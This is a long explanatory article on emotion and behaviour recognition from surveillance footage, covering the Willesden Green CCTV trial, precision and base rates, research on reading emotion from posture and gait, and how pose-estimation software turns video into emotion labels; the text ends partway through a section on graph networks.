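# Emotion Recognition from Surveillance Cameras: Accuracy, Consent and Privacy in Public Places

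## What is emotion recognition from surveillance cameras?

Emotion recognition from surveillance cameras means using software to estimate what people in a public place feel, or what they are about to do, from video of them. It belongs to affective computing, the branch of computer science that deals with devices for processing human emotion. Facial recognition, by contrast, compares a face with stored pictures to find out who somebody is. An emotion recognition system can label a passer-by "angry" without identifying her.

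Emotion recognition software can run on footage from existing surveillance cameras, such as those in a train station. When a woman walks quickly from the escalator to the ticket barriers, head forward and arms swinging, the software draws a box around her in each frame and locates her shoulders, elbows, wrists, hips and knees, a step called pose estimation. The joints, tracked over time, form her "skeleton". A few seconds later, the software might label her "walking, fast" or "angry, 0.71", or alert staff to "possible aggression". The 0.71 measures how closely the footage resembles the examples of anger in the software's training data. It is not the probability that she is angry, and she may be walking fast because she is late for a train.

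Transport for London's *Smart Station End of PoC Report* describes a trial at Willesden Green Underground station, where work began in 2021. Detection models ran on the station's existing CCTV and could notify staff about customers' movement and behaviour. This was behaviour detection, which is closely related to emotion recognition but flags actions, such as falling or pacing, and doesn't need to identify feelings.

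### Four kinds of claim

If a man near the barriers lifts one arm above his head, software could produce four descriptions of him, each requiring more evidence than the one before.

"His arm is raised" is a claim about movement. Making it requires the positions of a wrist and a shoulder in one or two frames, and anyone who doubts it can look at the frames.

"He is fighting" is a claim about an action. Software can't establish it from one raised arm, because the man may be waving to a friend. It has to follow several seconds of movement, usually of two people, and distinguish blows from horseplay. A careful viewer with the recording can still check the answer most of the time.

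The recording alone can't show that a man is angry, because people also fight out of fear or for show, and an angry person may stand still. To support the claim, someone must have established how reliably anger accompanies the recorded movements among similar people in similar places. That takes evidence from outside the video, such as people's own accounts of how they felt.

A claim about intention, such as "he is about to attack", also predicts what a person will do. Most angry people on a concourse attack nobody, and an attacker may look calm, so even a correct reading of anger does little to prove this claim. It is also hard to check, because if a guard steps in and nothing happens, nobody can tell whether the alarm prevented an attack or none was coming.

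The word "aggression" can mean an action, a mood or a plan, and this ambiguity caused problems in the Willesden Green trial. Transport for London "wanted to include acts of aggression" but was "unable to successfully detect" them, according to the report passages quoted in Techdirt's *Transport For London Adds AI To Its Cameras To Bust Fare Jumpers*. One reason was a lack of training data. The system instead issued an alert when someone raised their arms. PoliticsHome's *Test tube* praised this as a clever workaround but noted that it sometimes led to false positives. The system detected a movement, and treating that movement as a sign of aggression relied on a rule of thumb that the two often occur together.

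The British government's umbrella term, "inferential technology", covers all four kinds of claim. It refers to technology that analyses the body and its movements to infer things about a person, such as emotions or actions, and is broader than the EU AI Act's legal definition of an emotion recognition system. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) gives the example of software on live CCTV at a known suicide hotspot that alerts a police station when somebody repeatedly paces the area. The software detects the pacing, but the inference that the person may be suicidal comes from the choice of place and the officer who reads the alert, which may be enough for a welfare check.

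### Two ways of describing an emotion

A system that does name an emotion needs a vocabulary, and developers mostly choose between two.

The older scheme is a list of named categories. The usual list, influenced by the psychologist Paul Ekman, has six: happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust and surprise. Ekman holds that people everywhere express and recognise these emotions. Noroozi, Corneanu and colleagues (2018), in *Survey on Emotional Body Gesture Recognition*, report that this scheme has been by far the most common choice in affective computing, mainly because it is simple and claims to be universal. Its universality is disputed. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Emotion Recognition from Skeleton Data*, cite numerous studies in which age, gender and culture significantly influence how people express and perceive emotion.

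The other vocabulary uses scales instead of a list. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal from calm to highly activated. Anger is unpleasant and activated, sadness unpleasant and subdued, delight pleasant and activated, and contentment pleasant and subdued. Some versions add a third scale for dominance, the sense of being in control. Scales can record differences that a list of six words misses, but they are harder to connect to anything visible on camera, so many systems reduce them to a few categories, such as positive and negative.

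The choice matters in practice for surveillance. Lu and colleagues cite studies of body movement in which arousal accounts for more of the variation than any other scale. This may be a problem because, according to their summary of research on gait (a person's manner of walking), happy people and angry people both tend to walk faster, take longer steps and swing their arms more. The walk of the woman on the concourse may therefore show that she is activated but reveal very little about whether she is pleased. Security staff care mostly about the latter, since they do not need to respond to a supporter whose team has just won. The states they would most like to know about, such as planning a theft or contemplating suicide, are not on Ekman's list.

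### Why surveillance turns to the body

About 95% of the literature on automatic emotion recognition used faces, according to Noroozi and colleagues. Those faces tend to be large, well lit and turned towards the lens, and a ceiling camera seldom captures faces like that.

A face in surveillance footage can be too small to show fine expressions. If a camera with a picture 1,920 pixels wide covers a strip of concourse 20 metres across, each metre gets 96 pixels. A face 15 centimetres wide then gets about 14 pixels, too few to show a tightened lip, while a person 1.7 metres tall gets about 163 from head to foot. The face may also be turned away, bent over a phone, or covered by a scarf or mask. The trunk and limbs stay in view, which is why Lu and colleagues say the body makes emotion sensing possible at long range.

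The survey also calls the method privacy-preserving, because the software can discard the picture and keep only the skeleton. But it describes gait as an important biometric trait, meaning one that can help identify a person, which is hard to reconcile with the privacy claim.

The research behind body-based systems was done mainly in settings unlike a station. According to Lu and colleagues, posture data typically comes from actors performing emotions within an area less than a metre across, and gait data from participants walking back and forth along a set path. Commercial systems often still rely on the face. Zenus trained its software on a huge set of labelled facial expressions, and a company representative says in Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings* that it works on people wearing masks, hats and sunglasses.

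### Hits, misses and false alarms

Whatever state a system claims to detect, there are four possible results for each person it assesses. A *hit* is an alarm for someone who is in that state, and a *false alarm* is an alarm for someone who is not. A *miss* is the absence of an alarm for someone who is in that state, and a *correct silence* is the absence of an alarm for someone who is not.

The table uses invented numbers. A thousand people cross the concourse, 20 of them are angry, and the system flags 64.

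| | Really angry | Not angry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 15 (hits) | 49 (false alarms) | 64 |
| **No alarm** | 5 (misses) | 931 (correct silences) | 936 |
| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Four measures come out of it:

- The **base rate** is the share of the people scanned who are really in the state: 20 of 1,000, or 2%.
- **Sensitivity** is the share of people in the state whom the system flags: 15 of 20, or 75%.
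- The **false positive rate** is the share of people not in the state whom the system flags anyway: 49 of 980, or 5%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged people who are really in the state: 15 of 64, or about 23%.

A seller could truthfully advertise that this system catches three quarters of angry passengers and wrongly flags only one in twenty of the others, even though more than three in four of its alarms would be mistaken. Sensitivity and the false positive rate are each calculated from one column of the table. Precision is calculated from the top row, where false alarms outnumber correct ones because the vast majority of passengers are not angry.

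Precision therefore depends on how many people in the crowd are angry, as well as on the software. Suppose the operator cancels the evening trains and 200 of the thousand people are now angry. With sensitivity and the false positive rate unchanged, the system produces 150 hits and 40 false alarms, and precision rises to 79%.

Filling in the table also requires knowing who the 20 angry people are. An evaluator can count raised arms on the recording, but it is harder to establish who is angry, and harder still to establish what someone intends.

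### Who wants such systems

Police interest is the best documented in Britain. The Home Office consultation names technology that could help officers spot behaviour associated with criminal activity, as well as people who have collapsed or may be suicidal. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Biometrics consultation response* (2026) considers emerging technologies, including inferential ones, that could be highly relevant to police work on national security. The government responded to the consultation in November. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), ministers say they intend to introduce a statutory framework, partly to support the adoption of emerging overt surveillance technologies.

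Transport operators want warning of falls, fights and attacks, and some have gone further by trying to identify potential terrorists from their emotional state. The New York Times' *Heightened security, visible and invisible, blankets the Sochi Olympics* described train passengers being scanned for this purpose by VibraImage, which gauges emotional state from tiny movements of the head and neck. In *Suspect AI*, Wright (2020) found no reliable evidence that the product works.

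Shops and advertisers also use emotion recognition. The AI Now Institute's *Smile for the camera* quotes the researcher Shazeda Ahmed on malls and other retail centres in China that apply it to hundreds, potentially thousands, of people a day, and Lu and colleagues list market analysis among the field's applications. A retailer who wants to know whether people like a window display can use a week's average, in which some individual errors cancel out, whereas a police officer acts on a single alarm about one person. Suicide prevention also depends on single alarms, but a false alarm may lead only to an unneeded conversation, while a missed case may end in a death. The same error rates could therefore be acceptable for one of these uses but not for another.

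### From the control room to the product

The idea that dangerous people reveal themselves through how they act predates emotion recognition software. In-Mind's *Exposing an Armed Criminal* describes a US programme, Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), in which aviation and transport security officers looked for people whose behaviour suggested a threat.

*Potential Applications of Affective Computing in the Surveillance Work of CCTV Operators*, which Blechko, Darker and Gale presented at a conference in San Diego in July 2009, proposed giving a similar task to cameras. The three worked at Loughborough University on a project about gun crime. Their starting point was that operators watch too many screens at once, most of what they see is innocent, and their vigilance fades. Software could already alert operators to unusual patterns of movement, but the group thought that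 movement alone might be insufficient for judging what a person intends. They suggested a system that would constantly monitor people's faces, posture and gestures for emotional cues of "mal-intent" and alert an operator when it found them.

Their argument needs three things to be true: carrying a gun must change how a person feels, the feeling must show in the body, and an observer must be able to read it there. Blechko and colleagues had evidence for the first, as participants reported significantly more negative feeling when they carried a firearm than when they carried a harmless object of similar size and weight. The evidence did not support the third. CCTV operators and lay people watched staged footage and judged who was armed. They more often picked out the walkers whom the gun had made more anxious, so they did seem to rely on apparent emotion. Even so, their detection scores were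 consistently below zero, which is the score for guessing on the usual scale for such tests.

In an experiment by Blechko, Darker and Gale, in *The Detection of People Carrying Concealed Firearms, via CCTV*, 31 students with no experience of surveillance work watched 24 staged clips of people walking. The walker carried a hidden firearm in half the clips and a hidden harmless object in the other half. The students attributed different moods to the two groups. However, they rated the gun carriers' mood as more positive, when the carriers were known to have felt more aggressive. Blechko's doctoral thesis, *The detection of concealed firearm carrying trough CCTV* (2011), found that observers relied most on the face, upper body, gait, posture and arm movements. Their skill at reading non-verbal cues was not sufficiently related to their ability to spot who was armed.

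These laboratory studies tested people on acted footage, so they do not show whether a machine could find a cue that people overlook. However, the 2009 proposal was to model the software on how humans read emotion from gait, posture and faces, and the human observers had failed at that task.

Seventeen years later, cameras are sold with detection functions built in. Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026) found that British councils were installing AI cameras also marketed as able to detect weapons, trespass and "aggressive behaviour". Buyers choose which functions to switch on, and some councils have not yet used the facial recognition on their cameras. "Aggressive behaviour" could mean a raised arm, a punch, a temper or a threat, and a council would have to ask the seller which of these the camera measures.

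## How much do posture and movement reveal about what a person feels?

The observers at Loughborough failed to spot hidden guns by reading people's moods. Psychologists usually set an easier task, in which observers see a body with the face hidden and choose the emotion that fits it best from a short list. Observers often do well at this, but the implications for surveillance depend on what the researchers counted as a correct answer.

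Most research on posture and movement measures whether viewers agree about a person's emotion, or whether they recognise an emotion the person was told to express. Neither establishes what the person feels. If 90 of 100 viewers say that a student filmed walking across a room is sad, they may simply share an idea of how sad people walk. If the researcher had told him to walk sadly, their answer also shows that he can act sadness and that they can recognise the act. The usual way to find out what he feels is to ask him. An emotion recognition system in a station has to identify what passengers feel, because nobody has told them what to express.

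### Naming an emotion from a body

In a 1987 experiment by Joann Montepare and colleagues, ten women watched recordings of five people walking in ways that expressed sadness, anger, happiness or pride. The recordings left out the walkers' heads. *Emotion Recognition From Gait Analyses* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the observers identified sadness 94% of the time, anger 90%, happiness 74% and pride 56%. They also identified emotions more accurately in some walkers than in others.

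In *Attributing Emotion to Static Body Postures*, Coulson (2004) used still computer mannequins instead of people walking. He turned written descriptions of emotional postures into joint angles and generated 176 mannequins with no face, age or sex. Sixty-one students saw each posture from the front, from the side or from above and behind, and chose one of six emotions, so guessing would score about 17%. At least 90% of the students agreed on a few angry, happy and sad postures. Hardly any posture drew even 50% agreement on fear or surprise, and none did on disgust. The mannequins had no feelings to identify, and Coulson counted the most popular answer as correct, so these percentages measure only agreement among the students.

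At least 70% of the students saw anger in ten of the figures when viewed from the front, but in only one when viewed from above and behind, the angle at which a ceiling camera films anyone walking away from it. The students also tended to see happiness in figures with straight arms above shoulder height, and anger in figures with the arms forward and the elbows bent. The rule at Willesden Green, which treated raised arms as a sign of aggression, would therefore also flag the posture that these students associated with happiness.

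People recognize emotion more easily from a moving body than from a still one. Researchers often study this with point-light displays, which show a person only as dots at the joints, similar to the skeleton that pose estimation produces. Coulson reports earlier experiments in which observers of motionless dots scored above 30% only for happiness. When the dots moved, agreement ranged from 71% for fear to 96% for happiness.

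Putzolu, Sarasso and colleagues (2025) also found high scores in *The language of gait*. They showed 110 adults six-second clips of an actress on a treadmill with her face blurred, and had them choose from eight options. Each emotion had two clips. On the clip that more viewers recognised, all of them identified sadness, 98% identified anger, and 91% identified happiness and fear. Only 38% and 45% recognised the two clips of disgust, which viewers often mistook for fear or anxiety.

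An expert had coached the actress to walk in the ways that earlier research describes for each emotion. The scores therefore show that viewers know these patterns, but not whether angry or sad people actually walk like that. Strong acting probably also raised the scores, since about a third of the viewers mistook the happy walk they rated as less intense, one of two she performed, for a neutral walk. Most people crossing a station are not trying to show a stranger how they feel, so their emotions may be harder to recognize.

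### Typical patterns, and where they overlap

The table condenses the typical patterns that Lu and colleagues compiled from the literature.

| Emotion | Posture | Walk |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | Chest out, shoulders squared, fists clenched or a finger pointing | Fast, long strides, heavy steps, strong arm swing |
| Happiness | Upright and open, with lively arms and legs | Fast, long strides, bouncy, more arm swing |
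| Sadness | Shoulders bowed, trunk leaning forward, head low | Slow, short strides, little arm swing |
| Fear | Tense, limbs crossed or drawn in, head sunk between the shoulders | Quick, short steps, cautious |

Xu and colleagues describe an experiment in which thirty observers rated the movements of sixteen walkers. Joyful and angry walkers moved with similar force and speed. The main difference was that the joyful ones held their torsos more open and moved more loosely. Contented walkers looked like joyful ones with less energy, and neutral walkers resembled sad ones.

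Descriptions of how frightened people move conflict. Lu and colleagues list a lower overall speed, whereas Xu and colleagues cite work in which frightened walkers moved fast with short strides. An engineer programming a system to recognize fear from these descriptions would have to choose between them.

Psychologists have long disputed whether the body shows anything beyond the strength of a feeling. Wallbott (1998), in *Bodily expression of emotion*, tested this by coding the movements and postures of actors portraying different emotions. Some features seemed specific to particular emotions, but activation, or arousal, partly explained the differences in movement, and individual actors had pronounced habits of their own. *Emotion Expression In Body Action And Posture* (2012), which analysed ten professional actors portraying twelve emotions, gives more support to emotion-specific patterns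 and rejects the early assumption that body movement indicates only intensity. Both studies rely on actors, whose job is to make emotions distinguishable.

### Anger, joy and the late passenger

The trouble with arousal is clearest in measurements of walking speed. In *Gait Variability and Spatiotemporal Parameters During Emotion-Induced Walking*, Alvarez, Stout and colleagues (2025) asked 14 healthy young adults to write down personal memories of anger, joy, fear, sadness and an unemotional moment. Before each walk, participants reread a memory and set off once they strongly felt the emotion. Ankle sensors recorded their strides. Participants then rated what they had felt, and the researchers discarded 17 of the 210 walks because the intended feeling had been too weak.

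The average walking speeds were 1.25 metres per second for joy, 1.24 for anger, 1.22 for fear, 1.14 for the neutral memory and 1.12 for sadness. At these speeds, an angry walker would cross a 20-metre concourse about 1.4 seconds faster than a calm one and about an eighth of a second slower than a joyful one. Speed distinguished joy, anger and fear from sadness and the neutral memory, but barely distinguished anger from joy.

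If the woman who is late for her train normally walks at 1.14 metres per second and hurries at 1.24, her speed matches the average for angry walkers in the experiment. The experiment could detect the effect of anger because each participant also walked in a neutral state. A camera that records her walking once has no calm walk of hers to compare it with, so it can't tell from speed alone whether she is a slow walker in a hurry or a fast walker who is relaxed.

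Some differences between emotional and neutral walks remain when speed is roughly constant. One experiment in the review by Xu and colleagues compared emotional walks with neutral walks whose speeds were within 15% of each other. Happy and angry walkers moved their joints through wider angles than neutral walkers, and sad and frightened walkers through narrower ones. Angry and frightened walkers also bent their elbows more, while sad walkers carried their heads differently. In principle, software could use wide movements together with bent elbows to tell an angry walker from a hurried one, though a passenger hurrying with a phone in one hand and a bag on the other arm also has bent elbows.

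Valence may show more in people who stand still. *Effects of arousal and valence on standing kinematics and kinetics*, a study of young men, found that posture in quiet standing was sensitive to valence and that breathing movements reflected both valence and arousal. The researchers used motion capture, which tracks the body far more precisely than a station's CCTV. A camera covering a whole concourse could miss much of the movement of quiet breathing.

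### Winners and losers

Sport provides examples of strong emotion that is not acted. *Body cues, not facial expressions, discriminate between intense positive and negative emotions* (Aviezer, Trope and Todorov, 2012) used 176 photographs of professional tennis players, half taken just after the player won a point and half just after the player lost one. In one experiment, three groups of 15 viewers (Newsjacket, *Can You Read the Face of Victory?*, 2013) rated the pictures on a nine-point scale from negative to positive. Those who saw bodies, with or without faces, could tell winners from losers. Those who saw only faces could not, and they rated both sets as equally negative.

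The researchers then combined winners' faces with losers' bodies, and the reverse. In Princeton University's *Don't read my lips!* (2013), viewers usually judged the emotion by the body, so they read a winning face on a defeated body as negative. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to recognize emotions from body movement, at least when those emotions are at their peak.

The finding about bodies has held up. FORRT's *Body Cues, Not Facial Expressions, Discriminate Between Intense Positive and Negative Emotions*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two attempts to repeat the work. Camerer and colleagues (2018) again found that viewers rated winning and losing bodies differently. Pillaud and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments, which the atlas classes as mixed. The original effect on valence ratings reappeared, but the wider set of tasks only partly confirmed it. Participants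 in *Can We Distinguish Emotions from Faces?* also judged isolated bodies correctly and rated both kinds of face as negative.

The claim about faces needs more qualification. In *Thrill of Victory or Agony of Defeat?*, Aviezer, Messinger and colleagues (2015) had trained coders record the facial movements in the same photographs. Winners smiled in 27% of the pictures and losers in 10%. Winners had their mouths stretched open in 53% and losers in 32%. A statistical model based on these movements sorted 65% of the faces correctly. Yet telling some of 75 new viewers, truthfully, that more expressive faces were more likely to be winners did not help them. In *Can Perceivers Differentiate Intense Facial Expressions?*, viewers who had to choose between the two answers, instead of rating the face on a scale, were right 62% to 63% of the time.

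People overlook this cue but a measurement can find it, which is what sellers of emotion recognition need. However, the cue is weak, given that random guessing would sort half of the faces correctly. The photographs were also enlarged close-ups of people at moments of extreme emotion.

The tennis studies also have a gap in how they define a right answer. *Compositionality in the language of emotion* points out that the researchers assumed in advance what winners and losers express. The score shows who won the point but not how the player felt, and the player may have been relieved or still angry about the previous point. The pictures came from web searches for players "reacting to" a won or lost point, which were unlikely to return players who showed no reaction. Fritsch and colleagues (2023) note that a tennis player may shake his head and shout after losing one point and show nothing visible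 after losing another.

Fritsch, Nonnenmann and Englert (2026), in *An assessment of the recognition of post-performance non-verbal behaviour in table tennis*, showed 104 people 40 clips of men's doubles pairs in the German first division, each filmed immediately after a rally. The viewers correctly judged whether the pair had won or lost the point in 87% of cases. They did better with clips from the end of a set (90%), when more was at stake, than from the beginning (84%). Nobody had told the players what to express, so this is good evidence that people can read some unposed behaviour. But the viewers knew that a rally had just ended and that it had only two possible results. Software monitoring a concourse has no information about what has just happened to each passenger, and there are far more than two possible answers.

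### Matching the feeling itself

A few researchers have compared observers' judgments of people's emotions with what those people said they felt. Crane and Gross induced anger, sadness, contentment, joy and a neutral state in 42 students, filmed them walking, and had them report their feelings after each walk. Another 60 students watched the clips and chose one of ten emotions for each. Crane and Gross concluded that felt emotions affect how people move and that observers can recognise those emotions from the movement.

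A companion experiment on knocking was less encouraging. Gross, Crane and Fredrickson (2010), in *Methodology for Assessing Bodily Expression of Emotion*, asked people to recall emotional memories and then knock. The participants felt the intended emotion in nearly all the trials, but observers recognised it in relatively few. Perhaps a knock gives observers less information than several strides. Either way, the result shows that people can feel an emotion, and confirm that they feel it, without moving in a way that conveys it to others, whereas the acted studies don't separate feeling an emotion from expressing it.

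Even in these experiments, emotions are easier to recognise than they are in a station. The participants called up one emotion at a time, on request, and concentrated on it. A passenger may be annoyed with her employer, pleased about her weekend and worried about missing her connection, all within twenty metres of walking.

### Does the case against reading faces apply to bodies?

The best-known criticism of reading emotion from expressions concerns faces. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence that people scowl in anger, smile in happiness and so on. They agreed that people do so more often than chance would predict, but argued that this is not enough to infer an emotion from a facial movement.

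The first problem is limited reliability. Angry people often do something other than scowl, so a system that looks for scowls will miss many of them (low sensitivity, in the terms of the earlier table). *A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases* cites a meta-analysis in which over 75% of spontaneous expressions of the six basic emotions did not fit the standard pattern. Human observers typically classify spontaneous expressions correctly in 15% to 65% of cases, and software in 50% to 70%.

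This objection also applies fairly directly to bodies. Reliability fails when observers don't notice the emotion a person feels while knocking, or when a tennis player loses a point and shows nothing. The different personal habits of Wallbott's actors also support the objection.

The second reason is lack of specificity. People also scowl when they are concentrating, or for other reasons unrelated to anger, and each of those scowls can raise a false alarm. Bodies may be less specific than faces, because people also use them for practical tasks. Someone leaning forward under a heavy bag, for example, could appear to have the posture typical of sadness. Illness changes movement too. Xu and colleagues cite research in which depressed people walked more slowly and with shorter strides, a pattern close to the one for sadness, and doctors use gait to help diagnose disorders such as Parkinson's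 disease. Software would have to tell whether a passenger with a low-energy walk was sad or just tired, elderly or ill.

Barrett and colleagues' third reason is limited generalisability, meaning that researchers have not shown that the same patterns hold across enough situations and groups of people. Research on bodies has the same weakness. Alvarez and colleagues measured 14 active, healthy young adults from one university on a walkway about nine metres long. Crane and Gross filmed undergraduates, and undergraduates also judged the clips. Culture matters, and so does viewing angle, as Coulson found using mannequins. Findings from one camera position may therefore not hold at another.

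Researchers who defend common patterns of expression have several answers to the critique. In *Mapping the Passions*, published alongside it, Cowen, Sauter and colleagues (2019) argued that the problem lies largely in Ekman's old list of six emotions. They said that people distinguish dozens of emotions in expressions of the face, body and voice, and that studies limited to six standard poses miss most of these emotions. On this view, a triumphant posture is informative even though triumph is not on the list.

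Spontaneous behaviour may be more uniform across cultures than acted behaviour. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, a 2026 review, describes a comparison in which posed facial expressions differed more between Chinese and Dutch participants than spontaneous ones did. If the same is true of posture and movement, training on actors would understate how much people have in common. However, this evidence comes from faces, and subtle differences in intensity remained even in the spontaneous expressions.

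The table tennis study and the speed-matched walks support a modest version of the defence, which is that bodies carry some information about emotion beyond arousal and that viewers who know the situation can use it. This evidence falls far short of showing that anyone can identify one stranger's emotion without knowing the situation.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in method. *More than just smiling*, a 2026 review of positive expressions, observes that most studies test whether people can identify an expression, although theories of emotion are about how people produce one. Viewers may agree on what emotion dozens of expressions show, even if people rarely make those expressions when they feel it. Recent experiments still often use deliberate expressions. For instance, *Affective meaning from unlabeled biological motion* used point-light displays of 15 people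 trying to express anger, fear and happiness.

*More than just smiling* warns that studies of perception can also miss behaviour that is part of an expression but that human judges don't notice. Software might detect such behaviour, as the coders did with the tennis players' smiles and open mouths, which gives sellers of emotion recognition a possible argument for their products. To learn to do this, however, the software would need recordings of people whose feelings researchers had established by some means other than an observer's impression.

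## How does software turn camera footage into an emotion label?

The coders in the tennis study measured enlarged close-ups by hand, but software on a station concourse has to measure small, moving figures by itself. Most published systems do this in steps. They find each person in the frame, follow that person from frame to frame, locate the joints, smooth the result, and then either compute a few dozen measurements or pass the skeleton to a neural network. The output is a label with a score, and staff get an alarm if the score is high enough. Lu and colleagues warn that the intermediate steps introduce noise and carry errors forward, so an error in locating someone's elbow can produce the wrong emotion label.

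### Finding and following one person

A person detector is a neural network trained on pictures in which annotators have drawn boxes around people. It returns a box and a confidence score for each person it finds in a frame. A tracker then links the boxes across frames, usually by matching each new box to a nearby, similar-looking box from an earlier frame.

Linking a person's position from one frame to the next is harder at low frame rates. Suppose a woman crosses the concourse at 1.24 metres per second, in front of the camera whose picture has 96 pixels to the metre. She moves about 5 pixels between frames at 25 frames a second, and about 24 at 5 frames a second, which is more than half the width of her shoulders. In a dense crowd, another passenger may by then be closer to her old position than she is, and the tracker can attach her track to him. The track then switches from her walk to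 his, which may look like one person suddenly changing pace.

Mounting the camera high makes this step easier, because people hide less of each other from above. It makes the next step harder.

### From picture to skeleton

Getting a skeleton used to require reflective markers, wearable sensors or a depth camera. Lu and colleagues date the change to 2017, when methods such as OpenPose began to extract the joints of several people at once from ordinary video. These methods use neural networks to estimate how likely each joint is to lie at each point in the picture, and which direction each limb runs. The limb directions help the software match each elbow to the right shoulder.

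When a suitcase or another passenger hides a wrist, the software must either leave a gap or estimate the wrist's position from the rest of the body. The estimate reflects a typical pose, so it may miss whatever was unusual about the real one.

At 96 pixels per metre, one pixel covers about a centimetre. A woman 1.7 metres tall is 163 pixels high if the camera films her from the side, about 115 if it looks down at 45 degrees, and about 82 at 60 degrees. If she leans towards a high camera, she looks shorter rather than bent.

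Many emotion systems use three-dimensional joint positions, but a single ordinary camera doesn't record depth. The pose network estimates depth using patterns learned from people whose joint positions researchers had measured. If the woman walks straight towards the camera, her arms swing almost along its line of sight and hardly move in the picture, so the network's estimate of how far they swing is largely a guess.

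### Cleaning the skeleton

Estimated joint positions jitter even when a person stands still. Xu and colleagues describe two common remedies. One is a filter that suppresses movement faster than six cycles a second. The other replaces each joint position with a weighted average over five consecutive frames, with weights of 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16.

Suppose a wrist's horizontal positions in five frames are 100, 102, 130, 106 and 108 pixels, where the 130 is a glitch and the true position was 104. The filter's weighted average is (100 + 408 + 780 + 424 + 108) ÷ 16, or about 114, so the error falls from 26 pixels to 10. The filter also shrinks real sudden movements, such as a jab, in the same way. No filter can recover what a low frame rate misses. Footage at 5 frames a second cannot capture the pattern of any movement faster than 2.5 cycles a second.

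Software then usually shifts the skeleton so that the hips sit at the same point in every frame. The result no longer depends on where in the picture someone is walking, but the shift also removes the direct measure of walking speed. Software can then infer speed only from the movement of the limbs and the time each stride takes.

People far from the camera look smaller, so the software has to correct for size. Xu and colleagues describe a phone-camera system that divided the distances between joints by the height of the box around the person. If a ticket barrier hides a 1.7-metre-tall woman's legs below the knees, the box may cover only 1.25 metres of her height. Every scaled distance is then 36% larger, and an ordinary arm movement looks like a large one.

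Software also has to correct for differences in timing between recordings. *Single-Stream Multi-Feature Fusion with Temporal Robustness for Gait Emotion Recognition* (Lyu, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in E-Gait, the main public collection of walks labelled by emotion. Most of its real recordings have 240 frames over four seconds, while the rest last about one second and have between 18 and 75 frames. A common remedy is to keep every fifth frame of the long clips and repeat the last frame of the short ones until the lengths match. A hand moving at one metre per second then shifts 8.3 centimetres between frames in a long clip, but 1.7 centimetres in a short clip recorded at 60 frames a second. A network that measures movement per frame would register the same gesture as five times faster in the long clip.

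Lyu and colleagues instead take the ratio of each joint's motion to the hips' motion between the same two frames, so the time between frames cancels out. But someone who moves every part of the body twice as fast gets the same ratio, and speed is a large part of the difference between an angry walk and a sad one. Their model was especially prone to confusing those two emotions in the short clips, which they attribute to the small number of usable frames in those clips.

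### Measuring the movement

The measurements that software takes from a skeleton are called features. People designed the older ones by hand, drawing on psychological research like that in the previous section. The table gives common examples. In the formulas, *p* is the position of a joint in metres and Δ*t* is the time between two frames.

| Feature | Formula | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Joint speed | distance between *p* in this frame and *p* in the last one, ÷ Δ*t* | Faster suggests higher arousal |
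| Stride length | distance between two successive landings of the same foot | Longer suggests anger or happiness |
| Arm swing | furthest forward minus furthest back position of the wrist, relative to the hips | Larger suggests anger or happiness |
| Trunk angle | arctan (distance of neck in front of hips ÷ height of neck above hips) | Leaning forward suggests sadness |
| Angle at a joint | arccos (*u* · *v*), where *u* and *v* are arrows of length 1 from the joint to its two neighbours | Bent elbows suggest anger or fear |
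| Body expansion | area of the triangle between the neck and both hands | Larger suggests a positive emotion |

Suppose the woman's wrist is 0.30 metres in front of her hips and 1.00 metre above the floor in one frame, and 0.34 metres in front and 1.03 metres above in the next. It has moved 4 centimetres forward and 3 centimetres up, or 5 centimetres in a straight line. At 25 frames a second, the frames are 0.04 seconds apart, so the wrist's speed is 1.25 metres per second. If her neck is 10 centimetres in front of her hips and 50 centimetres above them, her trunk leans forward by about 11 degrees.

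Angles are sensitive to small errors in joint position. If her upper arm hangs straight down and her wrist is 20 centimetres in front of her elbow and 15 below it, the formula gives an elbow angle of 127 degrees (a straight arm is 180). If the pose network places the wrist 5 centimetres too high, which is about five pixels, the angle becomes 117 degrees. She now appears to bend her arm more, as angry and frightened walkers did in one of the experiments that Xu and colleagues reviewed.

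Holding an ordinary object can distort an emotion score more than measurement errors do. When a woman's hands hang 60 centimetres apart and 60 centimetres below her neck, the triangle formed by her neck and hands has an area of 0.18 square metres. When she holds a phone in both hands, 10 centimetres apart and 30 centimetres below her neck, the area shrinks to 0.015 square metres, a twelfth of the size. A compact posture is usually read as a sign of negative emotion, so checking a train time would push her score in that direction.

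### Combining hand-made and learned features

In *Identifying Emotions from Walking Using Affective and Deep Features* (2019), Randhavane, Bhattacharya and colleagues presented an early system that turned ordinary video into an emotion label. It classified walkers as happy, angry, sad or neutral. It learned from labels given by observers, so it predicted the emotion that people would perceive in a walk.

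It detected a person, cropped the picture around them and estimated 16 joints in three dimensions, which gives 48 numbers per frame. From a single stride, it computed 29 hand-designed features, 13 describing posture and 16 describing movement. It defined stride length as the largest distance between the left and right foot, which is closer to a step, or half a stride. The "stride lengths" reported by two systems may therefore differ by a factor of two for the same walk.

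In parallel, the system passed the sequence of poses through a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of neural network that processes a sequence in order and carries information forward from earlier frames. The LSTM's last layer produced 32 learned numbers in addition to the hand-made ones. A random forest, here a set of ten decision trees that each apply at most five tests in a row, used both sets of numbers to choose the category.

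The system matched the observers' label 80% of the time when it combined the hand-made features with the LSTM, compared with 68% using only the hand-made features and 55% using only the LSTM. The hand-made features probably helped because 1,384 walks are very few examples for learning human movement from scratch.

Randhavane and colleagues say their system needs joint positions for the whole body and assumes a natural walk without accessories such as a suitcase or mobile phone. These conditions exclude much of the crowd on a station concourse.

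### Treating the skeleton as a graph

Later systems mostly replaced the LSTM with a graph network. A graph here is a set of points joined by links, such as a skeleton, where the joints are the points and the bones are the links.

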